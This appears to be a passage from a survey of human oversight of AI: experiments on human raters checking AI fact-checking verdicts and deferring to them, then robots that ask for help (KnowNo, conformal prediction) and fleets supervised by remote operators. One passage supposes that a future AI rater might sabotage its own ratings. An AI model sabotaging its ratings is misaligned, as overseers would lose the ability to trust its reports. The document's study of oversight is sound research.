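If raters always responded as they did here, the full report would beat the quotations only where the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. On the 280 sentences, it was right 60.5% of the time. Where the AI is much more reliable than that, its verdict mostly stands without a person seeing it. A company that tested forms of help on all 1,918 sentences could therefore choose the wrong one for the sentences its raters get.

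In a further round, Jain and colleagues collected enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority vote of raters who saw the quotations scored 84.5% on the 280 sentences, which brought the accuracy of the whole system to 91.3%. Some of that improvement probably came from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. Individually, these raters scored 75.1%. In the last round, practised raters scored 74.1% with no help, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. The full report with its confidence score lowered their score to 70.0%. All the forms of help also slowed raters down, so it may be more efficient to have experienced staff work without them.

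The later studies found the same asymmetry with other designs. Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller gain may be due to chance. Shi and colleagues offered three candidate answers in random order and hid the model's confidence. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but on questions Sonnet had got wrong it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The records do not show that raters were assigned at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a person can correct the AI only on questions it got wrong, and an overall average would have hidden the loss on them.

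Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into parts and giving people only the parts the model was unsure of. This helped with long texts and factual searches but failed completely on deception. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the model wrote sub-questions about gardening, and nobody was asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

### The objection from human bias

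In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue that people's judgement may be biased as soon as they know what the AI has claimed. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and give more weight to information that supports what one already believes. Someone who expects a capable AI to be right may check its answer thoroughly and still notice mainly what supports it.

In the larger experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about surgery, law and Lojban, an invented language. They saw an answer and an argument from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and knew GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Then they researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also had a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong.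 The two groups finished with 73% and 74% correct, whereas accepting GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75%. Ten other people who never saw GPT-4's answers scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106 participants.

In a smaller experiment, 192 people questioned a chatbot and scored 71%, again below the 75% they would have got by always accepting its first answer. Those who first read arguments for both sides did better on questions the chatbot had got wrong, but not overall.

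Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using an unreliable chatbot did better than the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the chatbot were less likely to be right. The successful participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the chatbot's otherwise. If so, their advantage came from knowing answers that the chatbot got wrong, and it will shrink as models make fewer factual errors.

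Jain and colleagues do not discuss this paper, which appeared three months before theirs, but their results address part of it. In the first experiment, raters never saw the AI rater's verdict, so they couldn't defer to it, and they beat the AI rater on the sentences it was unsure of. The quotations then helped without measurable harm when the verdict was wrong. Hiding the verdict does not remove the bias entirely, because raters must still see the sentence under review, which is a chatbot's claim, and a rater who trusts chatbots may start out believing it.

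The prediction that people's advantage will shrink is harder to answer. Jain and colleagues accept that complementarity is a "moving target", but they give two other reasons for keeping people involved. Human values have to come from people, and a future AI rater might sabotage its own ratings. These are good reasons to want human judgement, but they don't make that judgement more accurate. Shi and colleagues suggest asking raters for their own answer before showing them any advice. Recchia's participants gave a first answer before doing any research, and still became more sure of GPT-4's mistakes. Letting people finish their research before they see the AI's answer would be a better test of this suggestion.

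## A household robot that asks which bowl you meant

A person asks a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. The robot can guess, and perhaps start a fire, or ask which bowl the person means. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used this example to introduce KnowNo, a method in which the robot's owner sets how often the robot may fail and a calculation determines when it has to ask. KnowNo's cut-off comes with a mathematical guarantee, unlike the one in the DeepMind fact-checking study. Many later methods for robots that ask questions extend KnowNo or use it as a baseline.

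### From an instruction to a short list

A language model plans the robot's actions. It receives a text description of the scene, the person's instruction and a few worked examples, and writes four possible next steps, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" and "put the metal bowl in the microwave". A program labels them A to D and adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". It then gives the model all five as a multiple-choice question and reads the probability the model assigns to each letter. Scoring letters instead of whole sentences avoids a bias towards short plans, because a sentence's probability shrinks with every word.

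A threshold then removes the unlikely options. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot shows them to the person, who picks the right one or stops the robot if none is right.

The hard part is choosing the threshold. A simple approach is to add options, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities add up to the success rate the owner wants. This works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated, and they often aren't.

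### How conformal prediction sets the threshold

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that uses a model's confidence, even if it is unreliable, to build a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It needs some calibration cases, which here are instructions for which somebody has recorded the right action. Each case gets a score:

score = 1 − probability the model gave to the right option

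A score near 0 means that the model favoured the right option, and a score near 1 means that it almost ruled it out. With N calibration cases and an error allowance ε, sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position

k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

If that score is q, the robot keeps every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

Suppose there are 19 calibration cases and the owner accepts a 20% error rate. Then k = 20 × 0.8 = 16. Here are 19 invented scores in order:

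0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33, 0.40, 0.48, 0.57, **0.65**, 0.74, 0.83, 0.95

The 16th is 0.65, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.35. For "put the bowl in the microwave", say the model gives 0.48 to the plastic bowl, 0.38 to the metal one and 0.14 to the other three options together. Two options pass, so the robot asks. For "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", it gives 0.90 to the plastic bowl, 0.06 to the metal one and 0.04 to the rest. Only one option passes, so the robot acts.

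The 16th score is the right one to use because, if a new instruction comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th among the twenty. It therefore has a 16 in 20 chance of ranking 16th or lower, in which case the right option passes the threshold. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

A stricter owner gets more questions:

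| Error allowance | Score used | Options kept | "The bowl" | "The plastic bowl" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16th (0.65) | 0.35 or more | asks | acts |
| 10% | 18th (0.83) | 0.17 or more | asks | acts |
| 5% | 19th (0.95) | 0.05 or more | asks | asks |

With an error allowance of 5%, the robot asks which bowl the person means even after being told. With an allowance of 1%, the formula requires a 20th score, but there are only 19, so the robot would have to keep every option and ask every time. That allowance requires at least 99 calibration cases.

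### What the guarantee covers

With a 20% allowance, the robot should succeed in at least 80% of new tasks if they resemble the calibration cases, the person answers correctly and the robot can physically do what it plans. The 80% is an average, so if two thirds of instructions are clear and the robot succeeds in 95% of those, it can fail half of the ambiguous ones and still meet the target.

The 80% success rate is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a set of 19 cases may happen to be unusually easy. With 19 cases, the true success rate typically varies by about nine percentage points either side of 80%. With 400, it varies by about two points. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and made the allowance slightly stricter, so that 99% of such sets would meet the target. Labelling the 400 cases took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks.

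The allowed failures can include dangerous ones. If the model gave 0.60 to the metal bowl and 0.30 to the plastic one, only the metal bowl would pass, and the robot would put it in the microwave without asking. The calculation counts that error the same as putting a cup on the wrong shelf.

The guarantee doesn't limit how often the robot asks, either. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, the new model tended to favour the letters D and E over A and B. KnowNo still met its target success rate, but the robot asked for help on 86% of tasks instead of 67%. A worse model can therefore make the robot more of a nuisance even when it meets its target.

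The guarantee also doesn't cover wrong answers from the person. If a robot asks about two thirds of its tasks and the person is wrong one time in ten, up to seven more tasks in every hundred will fail. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, point out that hard questions bring wrong or uncertain answers. Their program chooses which visible feature to ask about, such as colour or shape, by considering both how well it would narrow down the candidates and how easily people can answer.

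### Tasks with several steps

A robot that gets each step right 80% of the time completes only about half of its three-step tasks (0.8³ = 0.51). The symmetry argument doesn't hold across steps, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one calibration case and score it by the step where the model gave the right action the lowest probability. If the model gives the right actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the task's score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

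They find the threshold from these scores as before and apply it at every step. If the right action passes at the worst step, it passes at all of them, so the 80% now applies to the whole task. The robot doesn't need to know the later steps in advance. But a single doubtful step gives the whole task a high score, and high scores lower the threshold, so the robot asks more often.

### Results on simulated and real robots

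A simulated robot arm moved blocks and bowls according to instructions that were vague about the object ("receptacle"), the number ("a few blocks") or the position ("next to the green bowl"). KnowNo came closer overall to a success target of 85% than five alternatives. The closest alternative, Simple Set, uses the same probabilities but adds options until their probabilities sum to a chosen total. Where the instructions were most ambiguous, KnowNo needed up to 24% less human help than Simple Set for the same success rate. Across all the experiments, Ren and colleagues reported a reduction in human help of 10–24%.

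They also tested two physical robots, one that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes and one that tidied an office kitchen. To make the comparison fair, they tuned Simple Set to plan correctly as often as KnowNo.

| Task | Method | Plans correct | Tasks completed | Robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
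| | Never ask | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo lowered the rate of asking for help by 14 percentage points in both tasks. In the kitchen, it asked about 2.7 questions for each additional correct plan, compared with 3.2 for Simple Set. The food-sorting robot still asked for help at some point in 92% of its trials, so nobody could have left it unattended. The researchers deliberately made many instructions ambiguous, so an ordinary household would probably hear fewer questions.

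The kitchen robot planned correctly 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks, because it couldn't always carry out the plan. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) includes physical ability in the calibration. Its robot generates ten possible movements, predicts where each would lead, and uses a language model to compare the outcomes with the instruction, with "none of the above" as a further option. If several outcomes pass the threshold, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to take the controls and then learns from the correction.

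People controlled this robot for 6% of the steps when the task was to put a cup in one of two bins. The figure was 10% when a person watching the robot decided when to step in, and 16% when disagreement between copies of the control program triggered a request for help. In a block-insertion task, the rates were 5%, 6% and 26% respectively. These figures count a whole question as one step of control, which favours a robot that asks questions instead of handing over control. Because learning changes the robot's behaviour, the researchers have to recalibrate after each round.

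### Harder instructions and unfamiliar places

In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) suspected that KnowNo had done well because its test tasks were short and uniform. They repeated one of the experiments on the original tasks and got a similar result, with a 79% success rate and questions asked about 80% of tasks. Then they wrote 1,000 pairs of longer kitchen instructions. In one pair, the robot must make coffee and pour it into "a ceramic mug" or just "a mug", in a kitchen that has both a ceramic mug and a glass one. It should ask which mug to use only when told "a mug". Other pairs test whether the robot can avoid asking questions with obvious answers, such as whether to wash the vegetables before making a salad.

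With language models from 2023 and 2024, robots using KnowNo or two related methods mostly asked about every instruction or about none. When an ambiguous instruction was paired with a clear version, KnowNo kept more options for the ambiguous one in 16% of pairs with GPT-4 and 40% with Llama 3. These figures come from the study's table; its text gives a lower one. A simple prompt asking the model to label its answer "certain" or "uncertain" usually produced more accurate sets of options. Ivanova and colleagues had calibrated on examples from the same collection as the test instructions, so unfamiliar tasks can't explain the result. Conformal prediction guarantees that the set will usually contain the right option, but not that it will grow when an instruction is vague.

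Better training can make the sets smaller. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, recalculated the threshold at intervals while they trained a small language model. They penalised the model whenever the right action passed the threshold but a rival action passed too. The model directed a simulated robot that moved keys, balls and boxes around a grid. Before training, it needed help at every step. This is how often it asked afterwards:

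| Success target | Ordinary training | CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% of steps | 1.0% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% |

The advantage nearly disappears at the strictest target, where the robot asks thirteen times as often as at 85%. Wang and colleagues then moved the robot to a miniature street with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, without recalibrating. With a 95% target, it asked at 6.0% of steps, compared with 11.7% after ordinary training, and 98.1% of its plans were correct. But this was a fairly mild change, because the four kinds of task stayed the same.

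A change is more serious when it introduces something the calibration data never contained. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a warning system designed to miss 5% of failures. When a quarter of the calibration runs started in the upper half of a room, the miss rate stayed near 5% however often later runs started there. When no calibration runs started there, the miss rate rose significantly as such runs became more common. This suggests that calibration data can have the wrong proportions and still work, as long as it includes every kind of failure.

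The robot can also keep adjusting its threshold after it starts work. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) presents a method that makes a robot ask more often when its predictions become uncertain and less often when they recover, even if people only sometimes give it feedback. This kind of guarantee applies over the long run, so the robot can still make several mistakes in a row just after conditions change.

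In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) tested what happens when developers set up a robot's rules in one place and use them unchanged in another, using small, current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Many commercial models no longer provide the probabilities that KnowNo relies on, so Derner asked each model the same question ten times and counted the answers. All ten answers matched on 74–98% of calibration instructions, depending on the model, so the counts gave little information about how sure the model was.

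CATWAY combines these votes with the model's ratings of how ambiguous, impossible or risky an instruction is. It estimates the probability that the instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. Like the act-or-ask rule, it then compares expected losses to choose whether to act, ask or refuse. The loss is 1 for asking about a clear instruction, 5 for acting on an ambiguous one and 20 for acting on an unsafe one. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or ambiguous, the robot acts when the probability that it is clear exceeds 5/6.

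Derner fitted the system to 432 household instructions and then tried it on other household instructions, on a factory arm and a delivery robot, and on a set of smart-home navigation tasks that other researchers had written. These are the average losses per instruction:

| Method | Household | Factory and delivery | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Conformal rule based on KnowNo | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
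| Model told the costs | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Model asked directly | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

Derner notes that the conformal guarantee no longer holds when the domain changes, but the conformal rule still did about as well as CATWAY in the new domains, and neither method carried out any of the 142 unsafe instructions. This is encouraging for KnowNo's approach, although all four methods scored better in the new domains than in the original one, so the new domains may not have been a hard test. CATWAY was also more cautious with clear household instructions, acting on only 72% of them, compared with 92% when the model chose for itself.

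### Do models ask less when questions cost more?

KnowNo ignores the burden a question places on the person, and CATWAY accounts for it outside the language model. A model might be able to weigh that burden itself if told how large it is. Pathak and Krishna tested this with six small open models and the simulated arm that drops objects. Shown only camera images, two of the models diagnosed about 32% of these failures correctly. At that accuracy, the act-or-ask rule favors asking until the burden of a question reaches about 5.3 retries, and acting on the diagnosis above that level.

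None of the models followed this rule. Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano, like Qwen, asked about every failure at every price. InternVL3's ask rate drifted between 97% and 77%. Cosmos-Reason2 responded to the wording of the prompt instead of the price. It asked about 89% of failures when the prompt listed the costs, but only 11% when the prompt told it to ask if its confidence was below the calculated threshold. It always put its confidence at 100.

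The order of the options mattered too. Qwen chose "cannot be determined" for every dropped object when it came last in the list of possible causes. After Pathak and Krishna moved it to the top, Qwen almost never chose it and picked the second option in 33 of 35 cases. GPT-3.5 had a similar bias toward options D and E. KnowNo compensated for that bias by asking more often, but a robot that relies on the model's own decision to ask lacks that protection.

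A single answer raised the accuracy of the four models with usable data to between 70% and 81%. Always guessing the most common cause would have scored 40%. The models' questions were less impressive. The two models that the researchers studied most closely mostly asked the person to confirm a guess about the cause. Neither ever asked "what went wrong?", even after stating that the cause was impossible to determine.

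Choosing which failures to ask about using the probabilities behind Pixtral's answers achieved 56% of the possible saving, while using its stated confidence achieved none. KnowNo uses probabilities of this kind, which is an advantage where developers can still access them.

The newer models Derner tested made better decisions when the prompt included the costs. But Derner gave them only one set of costs, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would ask less if asking cost more.

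### Asking when help is likely to be useful

All these methods start from the robot's doubts or the limits of its skills. But a robot can also get stuck where a person can't do much to help, and an alert then only wastes that person's time. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), Jiang, Paris and colleagues used 134 simulated tunnel explorations to train a program to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after a person stepped in. Training rewarded alerts that led to progress and penalised those that didn't.

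Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, as it explored an outdoor area. When it got stuck, they could guide it by placing a marker on a map. They also had to check the robot's labels for objects in its photographs, so they couldn't watch it constantly. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order. One had no alerts. In another, fixed thresholds triggered an alert if the robot moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds or found no new ground for ten seconds. In the third, the learned program decided when to alert them.

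| | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot explored 14% more ground and sent 37% fewer alerts with the learned program than with fixed thresholds. It also recovered about three seconds faster after an alert, but that difference may be due to chance. People reported a lighter workload with the learned program, but their trust in the robot did not differ significantly between sessions.

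The robot might have freed itself without human help, so Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 simulated situations with and without it. The robot covered 7.7 m² more with help. In simulation, the learned program also beat two methods more sophisticated than fixed thresholds, but the outdoor study didn't include them. Unlike KnowNo, the program doesn't guarantee a success rate. Each person in the study also supervised only one robot, so alerts from different robots never competed for their attention.

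## A few supervisors for a hundred robots

When a warehouse or delivery robot gets stuck, a remote employee can take control until the robot can continue. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) notes that Amazon, Waymo and several other companies already work this way. The paper studies how a small staff should divide its attention among a hundred robots that are still learning, a problem it names *interactive fleet learning*. Unlike the people who supervised Spot, this staff must choose between robots that need help at the same moment, and the choice also affects what the whole fleet learns.

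### How one correction reaches every robot

In *imitation learning*, a robot learns a task from recordings of a person doing it. Each recording pairs sensor readings with the person's next action. Training on these pairs produces a *policy*, a program that predicts the person's action from the sensor readings.

The predictions are never perfect, and the errors build up. Someone who is good at pushing a cube across a table keeps it near the middle, so the recordings contain few examples of a cube at the edge. If the robot pushes slightly crookedly, the cube moves towards the edge, where the policy has fewer examples to draw on, and the next push is likely to be worse. If a robot has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the situations that the recordings cover, and can't return to them, only about 37% of its 100-step attempts stay within those situations.

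DAgger, the training method mentioned earlier, addresses this by recording what an expert would do in the situations the robot itself gets into. Fleet-DAgger applies it to many robots running the same policy. While a person steers one robot out of trouble, the program adds each situation and the person's action to a shared dataset, and it keeps retraining the policy on all of that data. The other ninety-nine robots can then handle that situation better too.

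When a delivery robot tips over, someone has to set it upright. This *hard reset* gets the robot moving again but contains no action that the robot could imitate, so the program leaves it out of the dataset. Supervisors who spend all day on resets therefore keep the fleet running but don't help it improve.

### Return on human effort

To compare ways of assigning supervisors, Hoque and colleagues defined a score, the *return on human effort*. In their experiments it amounts to

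return = (supervisors ÷ robots) × tasks completed ÷ (1 + human time)

Human time is the total time all supervisors spend helping, in units of 100 time steps. The 1 only prevents division by zero. Without it, the score would be the average number of tasks per robot divided by the average time each supervisor spends helping.

Suppose 100 robots with ten supervisors complete 600 tasks, and the supervisors give 20,000 steps of help in total, or 200 units of 100 steps. The return is 0.1 × 600 ÷ (1 + 200), or about 0.30. With a better way of assigning the same supervisors, the robots complete 750 tasks and need only 10,000 steps of help. The return is then 0.1 × 750 ÷ (1 + 100), or about 0.74. This is about two and a half times as high, although the robots completed only a quarter more tasks.

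The score doesn't count the time supervisors spend waiting. If the company hired ten more people, and the total help and the number of tasks stayed the same, the return would double. The score is therefore reasonable for comparing ways to assign a fixed staff, but poor for deciding how many people to hire.

### Which robot gets the next free person

At every time step, Fleet-DAgger assigns supervisors as follows:

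1. It gives each robot a priority score. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.
2. It leaves people where they are if they are in the middle of a reset or have been steering a robot for less than a minimum time.
3. It sorts the other robots from the highest score to the lowest.
4. It assigns the remaining people to the robots at the top. Someone who has completed the minimum time stays with the same robot if it still needs help more than the others.

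The minimum time keeps people from jumping between robots. In simulation, five steps worked better than one, which returned control too early, and better than 20 or more. A person who steers for a long time eventually demonstrates situations that arise under human control, which the policy already has recordings of.

The priority score can reflect different things. Suppose one supervisor is free and four walking robots are in these situations:

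| Robot | Situation | Uncertainty | Risk of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lying on its side | not counted | has already fallen |
| B | On unfamiliar ground | 0.30 | 0.2 |
| C | Losing its balance on familiar ground | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| D | Walking normally | 0.01 | 0.1 |

A rule that puts stuck robots first sends the supervisor to A. This restores lost output at once, but the fleet learns nothing from it. Ranking robots by uncertainty, measured by how much the outputs of several copies of the policy differ, puts B first and adds examples where the policy has the fewest. Ranking by risk puts C first and may prevent a reset later, but it requires a second model that estimates the chance of a fall, and that model must be trained on examples of falls.

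Hoque and colleagues combined all three in a rule that sends supervisors to stuck robots first, then to uncertain ones, then to those at risk. But for the first 250 to 2,500 of 10,000 steps, depending on the task, supervisors leave stuck robots where they are, because a robot that has barely begun to learn would soon get stuck again. They do more good in that period by steering the robots that can still move.

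### A hundred robots with ten simulated supervisors

Hoque and colleagues tested the rule on three simulated fleets, each with 100 robots and ten supervisors: two-legged walkers, four-legged walkers and robot hands turning a cube. In all three, robots completed more tasks during training under the combined rule than under any alternative, and the return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high. The alternatives included learning only from demonstrations made in advance.

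The researchers then stopped all steering and ran the trained policies for another 10,000 steps, with people available only for resets. These are the tasks each fleet completed:

| Who got help during training | Two-legged | Four-legged | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (demonstrations only) | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| Robots chosen at random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Uncertain robots first | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
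| Stuck, then uncertain, then at risk | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| A supervisor controls every robot throughout | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

Random assignment did surprisingly well. It used about as much human time as the combined rule, and with it the two-legged robots learned almost as well and the hands learned better. The four-legged robots did clearly better under the combined rule, completing 24% more tasks and falling 64 times instead of 232. The amount of help evidently contributed a lot to the fleets' learning, while the choice of which robot to help mattered less consistently. Oh and colleagues found much the same with prompts for language models, and the small experiment with the cube-lifting arm had similar results.

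Another test varied the number of supervisors. A single supervisor could not reset the walking robots as fast as they fell, so the workload exceeded 1. Ten supervisors gave the highest return on human effort. With 25, the robots completed more tasks than with ten, but 50 supervisors did hardly better than 25.

The ten supervisors in these simulations were reinforcement learning agents that had already mastered the task. They never had to work out what was happening, switched robots instantly, didn't tire and all behaved identically. A person who takes over a robot first has to work out where it is and what went wrong. ThriftyDAgger's measure of burden includes a delay for every switch, but here the delay was zero. If a person needed five steps to understand the situation and then steered for the minimum of five, half their time would go to understanding it. The simulations can't show how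 well a rule that switches supervisors between robots so often would work with people.

### Four robot arms and two people

A smaller experiment did use real people. Four robot arms, at two sites half a mile apart, each had to push a small cube to a target. The researchers supervised the arms themselves, working in pairs. They could steer an arm over the internet by choosing one of four directions to push, or move the cube by hand after it reached the edge.

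The combined rule again did best, completing more tasks with fewer resets, less idle time for the arms and a higher return on human effort. But the margins were small, and Hoque and colleagues suggest two reasons. Risk is harder to estimate from camera images than from the exact measurements available in a simulation. People are also less consistent than programs. If the cube has to move up and to the left, a person may push it up first one time and left first the next. The policy then splits its prediction between the two, which looks like uncertainty and triggers a request for help, even though either push would be fine.

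Real supervisors also differ from one another, so *IIFL* (2023) extends the method to a staff in which each person may do the task differently.

### ARMADA's failure detector

In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) worked on detecting when to call a person to help a robot, so that one person could look after several robot arms without watching any of them. Their detector, FLOAT, compares the robot's current attempt with successful demonstrations, initially 50 per task.

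The policy already turns each camera image into a list of numbers. FLOAT compares the lists from the attempt so far with those from each demonstration, using a mathematical technique called *optimal transport* to find the matching with the smallest overall difference. The failure index is the difference for the closest demonstration. If the differences for three demonstrations are 0.08, 0.05 and 0.11, the index is 0.05. The threshold comes from earlier successful attempts, and might be the level that 95% of them stayed below. If it is 0.09 and the index jumps to 0.14 because a mug has slipped, the robot adds a request for help to a queue. ARMADA doesn't give requests priority scores, and the first free operator takes the oldest one.

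Steering the arm can't fix every accident. If the arm tips over a cup of marbles, for example, nobody can finish pouring them into the bowl. In such cases, ARMADA returns the arm to where it was when the index was last at or below a fifth of its current value, while a person puts the marbles back. The person can then demonstrate the right movement from that position.

Yu and colleagues report that FLOAT averaged nearly 95% accuracy across four tasks, giving equal weight to failures it caught and successes it left alone. In a separate comparison, it scored 94.5% on pouring marbles but only 80% on hanging a mug on a holder, where it missed 22% of failures and interrupted 18% of successful attempts. The figures presumably come from different runs, because the four-task average could not be close to 95% if it included both of those results. False alarms matter more as a fleet grows, because each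 one takes up an operator whom another robot may need.

After two rounds of retraining, ARMADA's human intervention rate had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius, an earlier system that also learns from corrections. ARMADA's rate had more room to fall because it started higher, since resetting the scene for another try takes extra human work. But Sirius needs someone to watch the robot the whole time, which the intervention rate doesn't count. ARMADA's success rates improved by 25.9% on average, more than four times the improvement with Sirius.

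The researchers then had three robots fold towels at the same time, each in a different setting, and tested the policy in a fourth, new setting. The policy improved faster than one trained on a single robot, but people spent more than twice as long intervening in each 20-minute session. The extra robots filled the operator's idle time with useful corrections, so the policy learned more from each hour the operator was on duty.

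### Robots per person in 2026

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a training system from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has two people supervising twelve robot arms that do laboratory chores. One wears a virtual-reality headset and steers whichever robot needs rescuing, a skill that can take months to learn. The other walks among the robots, calls for a rescue by pressing a key on a portable keyboard and puts objects back in place. A model trained on past calls can also trigger a rescue, but somebody still watches the robots all day. *HELP* therefore reaches six robots per person with supervision that is largely human-gated.

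| Task | Success at first | After round 1 | After round 2 | Human rescues used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a beaker in a refrigerator | 20% | 45% | 80% | 201, then 242 |
| Load a microplate reader | 30% | 45% | 90% | 168, then 134 |
| Move four test tubes | 35% | 55% | 95% | 352, then 300 |
| Add a stir bar to a beaker and place it on the stirrer | 55% | 90% | not needed | 230 |

The policy learned from both the rescues and the useful parts of the robots' own attempts, which another model had selected. Success improved much less when the policy learned from the same rescues alone. After round 2, for example, the test-tube robots succeeded 70% of the time instead of 95%. The rescues also made the robots slower at three of the four tasks after round 1, because the robots had learned to recover from mistakes but still made them. Loading the microplate reader went from 83 seconds to 91 after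 round 1, then fell to 78 after round 2.

Larger fleets also rely more on the robots' own experience. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots that restocked shelves, made tea and packed shoes. The policy learned from successes, failures and occasional human corrections. After four hours, or about 60 robot-hours, it scored 0.91 out of 1 on the long tasks, compared with 0.73 for a method that only imitates successful attempts and corrections.

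The largest of these fleets had 96 robots. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) first trained policies for five tasks on human demonstrations and corrections, then stopped all human steering. After that, whenever an attempt failed, a program took a segment of up to three seconds from just before the end and searched for similar moments in successful attempts by any robot in the fleet. It then trained the policy more heavily on what those robots had done. The success rate for packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

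People still marked each attempt as a success or failure, put the objects back and watched for danger. The fleet made 9,834 attempts in just under seven hours. If marking each attempt and clearing up after it took 30 seconds, the work would have taken 82 hours, enough to keep twelve people busy throughout. Each would have looked after eight robots, not many more than at the Shanghai laboratory. On average, only 65 of the 96 robots were working. Faults took up 1.3% of the fleet's time, so most of the others were probably waiting for someone to reset the scene. Some of this work is needed only in training, since a robot packing phones in a factory would get the next phone from the production line.

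### Does supervision pay for itself?

The case for fleet learning is that robots learn from human interventions and so need fewer of them later. Suppose each of 100 robots meets the same kind of failure once every 50 hours, a rescue takes three minutes, and the robots' shared policy learns to avoid the failure after 40 rescues. The fleet produces two of these failures an hour, so learning takes 20 hours and requires two hours of human work. A fleet of 1,000 robots needs the same two hours of work and learns in a tenth of the time. If failures follow this pattern, the human work per robot falls as the fleet grows.

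Humans have more work to do if each failure has a local cause, such as an awkward ramp at one customer's building. Suppose a company has 50 sites with ten kinds of failure at each. If the ten are the same everywhere, teaching the robots to avoid them takes 20 hours of human work in total. If every site has its own ten, it takes 1,000 hours, and each new site adds another 20. Learning is also slower, because ten robots at one site take 200 hours to produce 40 examples of the same failure.

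There is good evidence that corrections carry over from one robot to another of the same model. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the researchers tested every policy on two robots that had contributed no data. Corrections raised average success on the five tasks from 36.3% to 81.0%. *SOP* (2026) describes a similar system in which success after three hours of training rose from 80.5% with one robot to 92.5% with four, probably because the policy no longer adapted to the quirks of one workstation. *Training in Deployment* (2026) reports that, in tests on four tasks, people intervened less often as training went on.

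On the three hardest of the five tasks, however, training on one robot's corrections could leave the policy worse than training on demonstrations alone did. Larger fleets fixed this, but beyond a certain size the gains levelled off on two of these tasks, and success fell on the third, assembling a stool. *Learning from Fleet Experience* gives two possible explanations for the levelling off: limits on how much people could monitor and correct, and changes in the data they collected.

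The supervisors' skill may set another limit. The people who steered these robots completed the five tasks about 81% of the time, almost exactly the rate that the policies reached by learning from corrections. This may be a coincidence, but a robot that copies people is unlikely to become much better than they are. The robots later averaged 97.3% by learning from their own successes. At that level, calling a remote operator would often mean giving the task to someone worse at it, and people would be more useful for judging results and fixing problems on site.

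Human correction doesn't fix some failures. After training with ARMADA, robots still misjudged how far a mug was turned or how deeply the gripper held a cup. Yu and colleagues attribute these mistakes to what the policy can perceive, and demonstrating the right movement again doesn't improve its perception.

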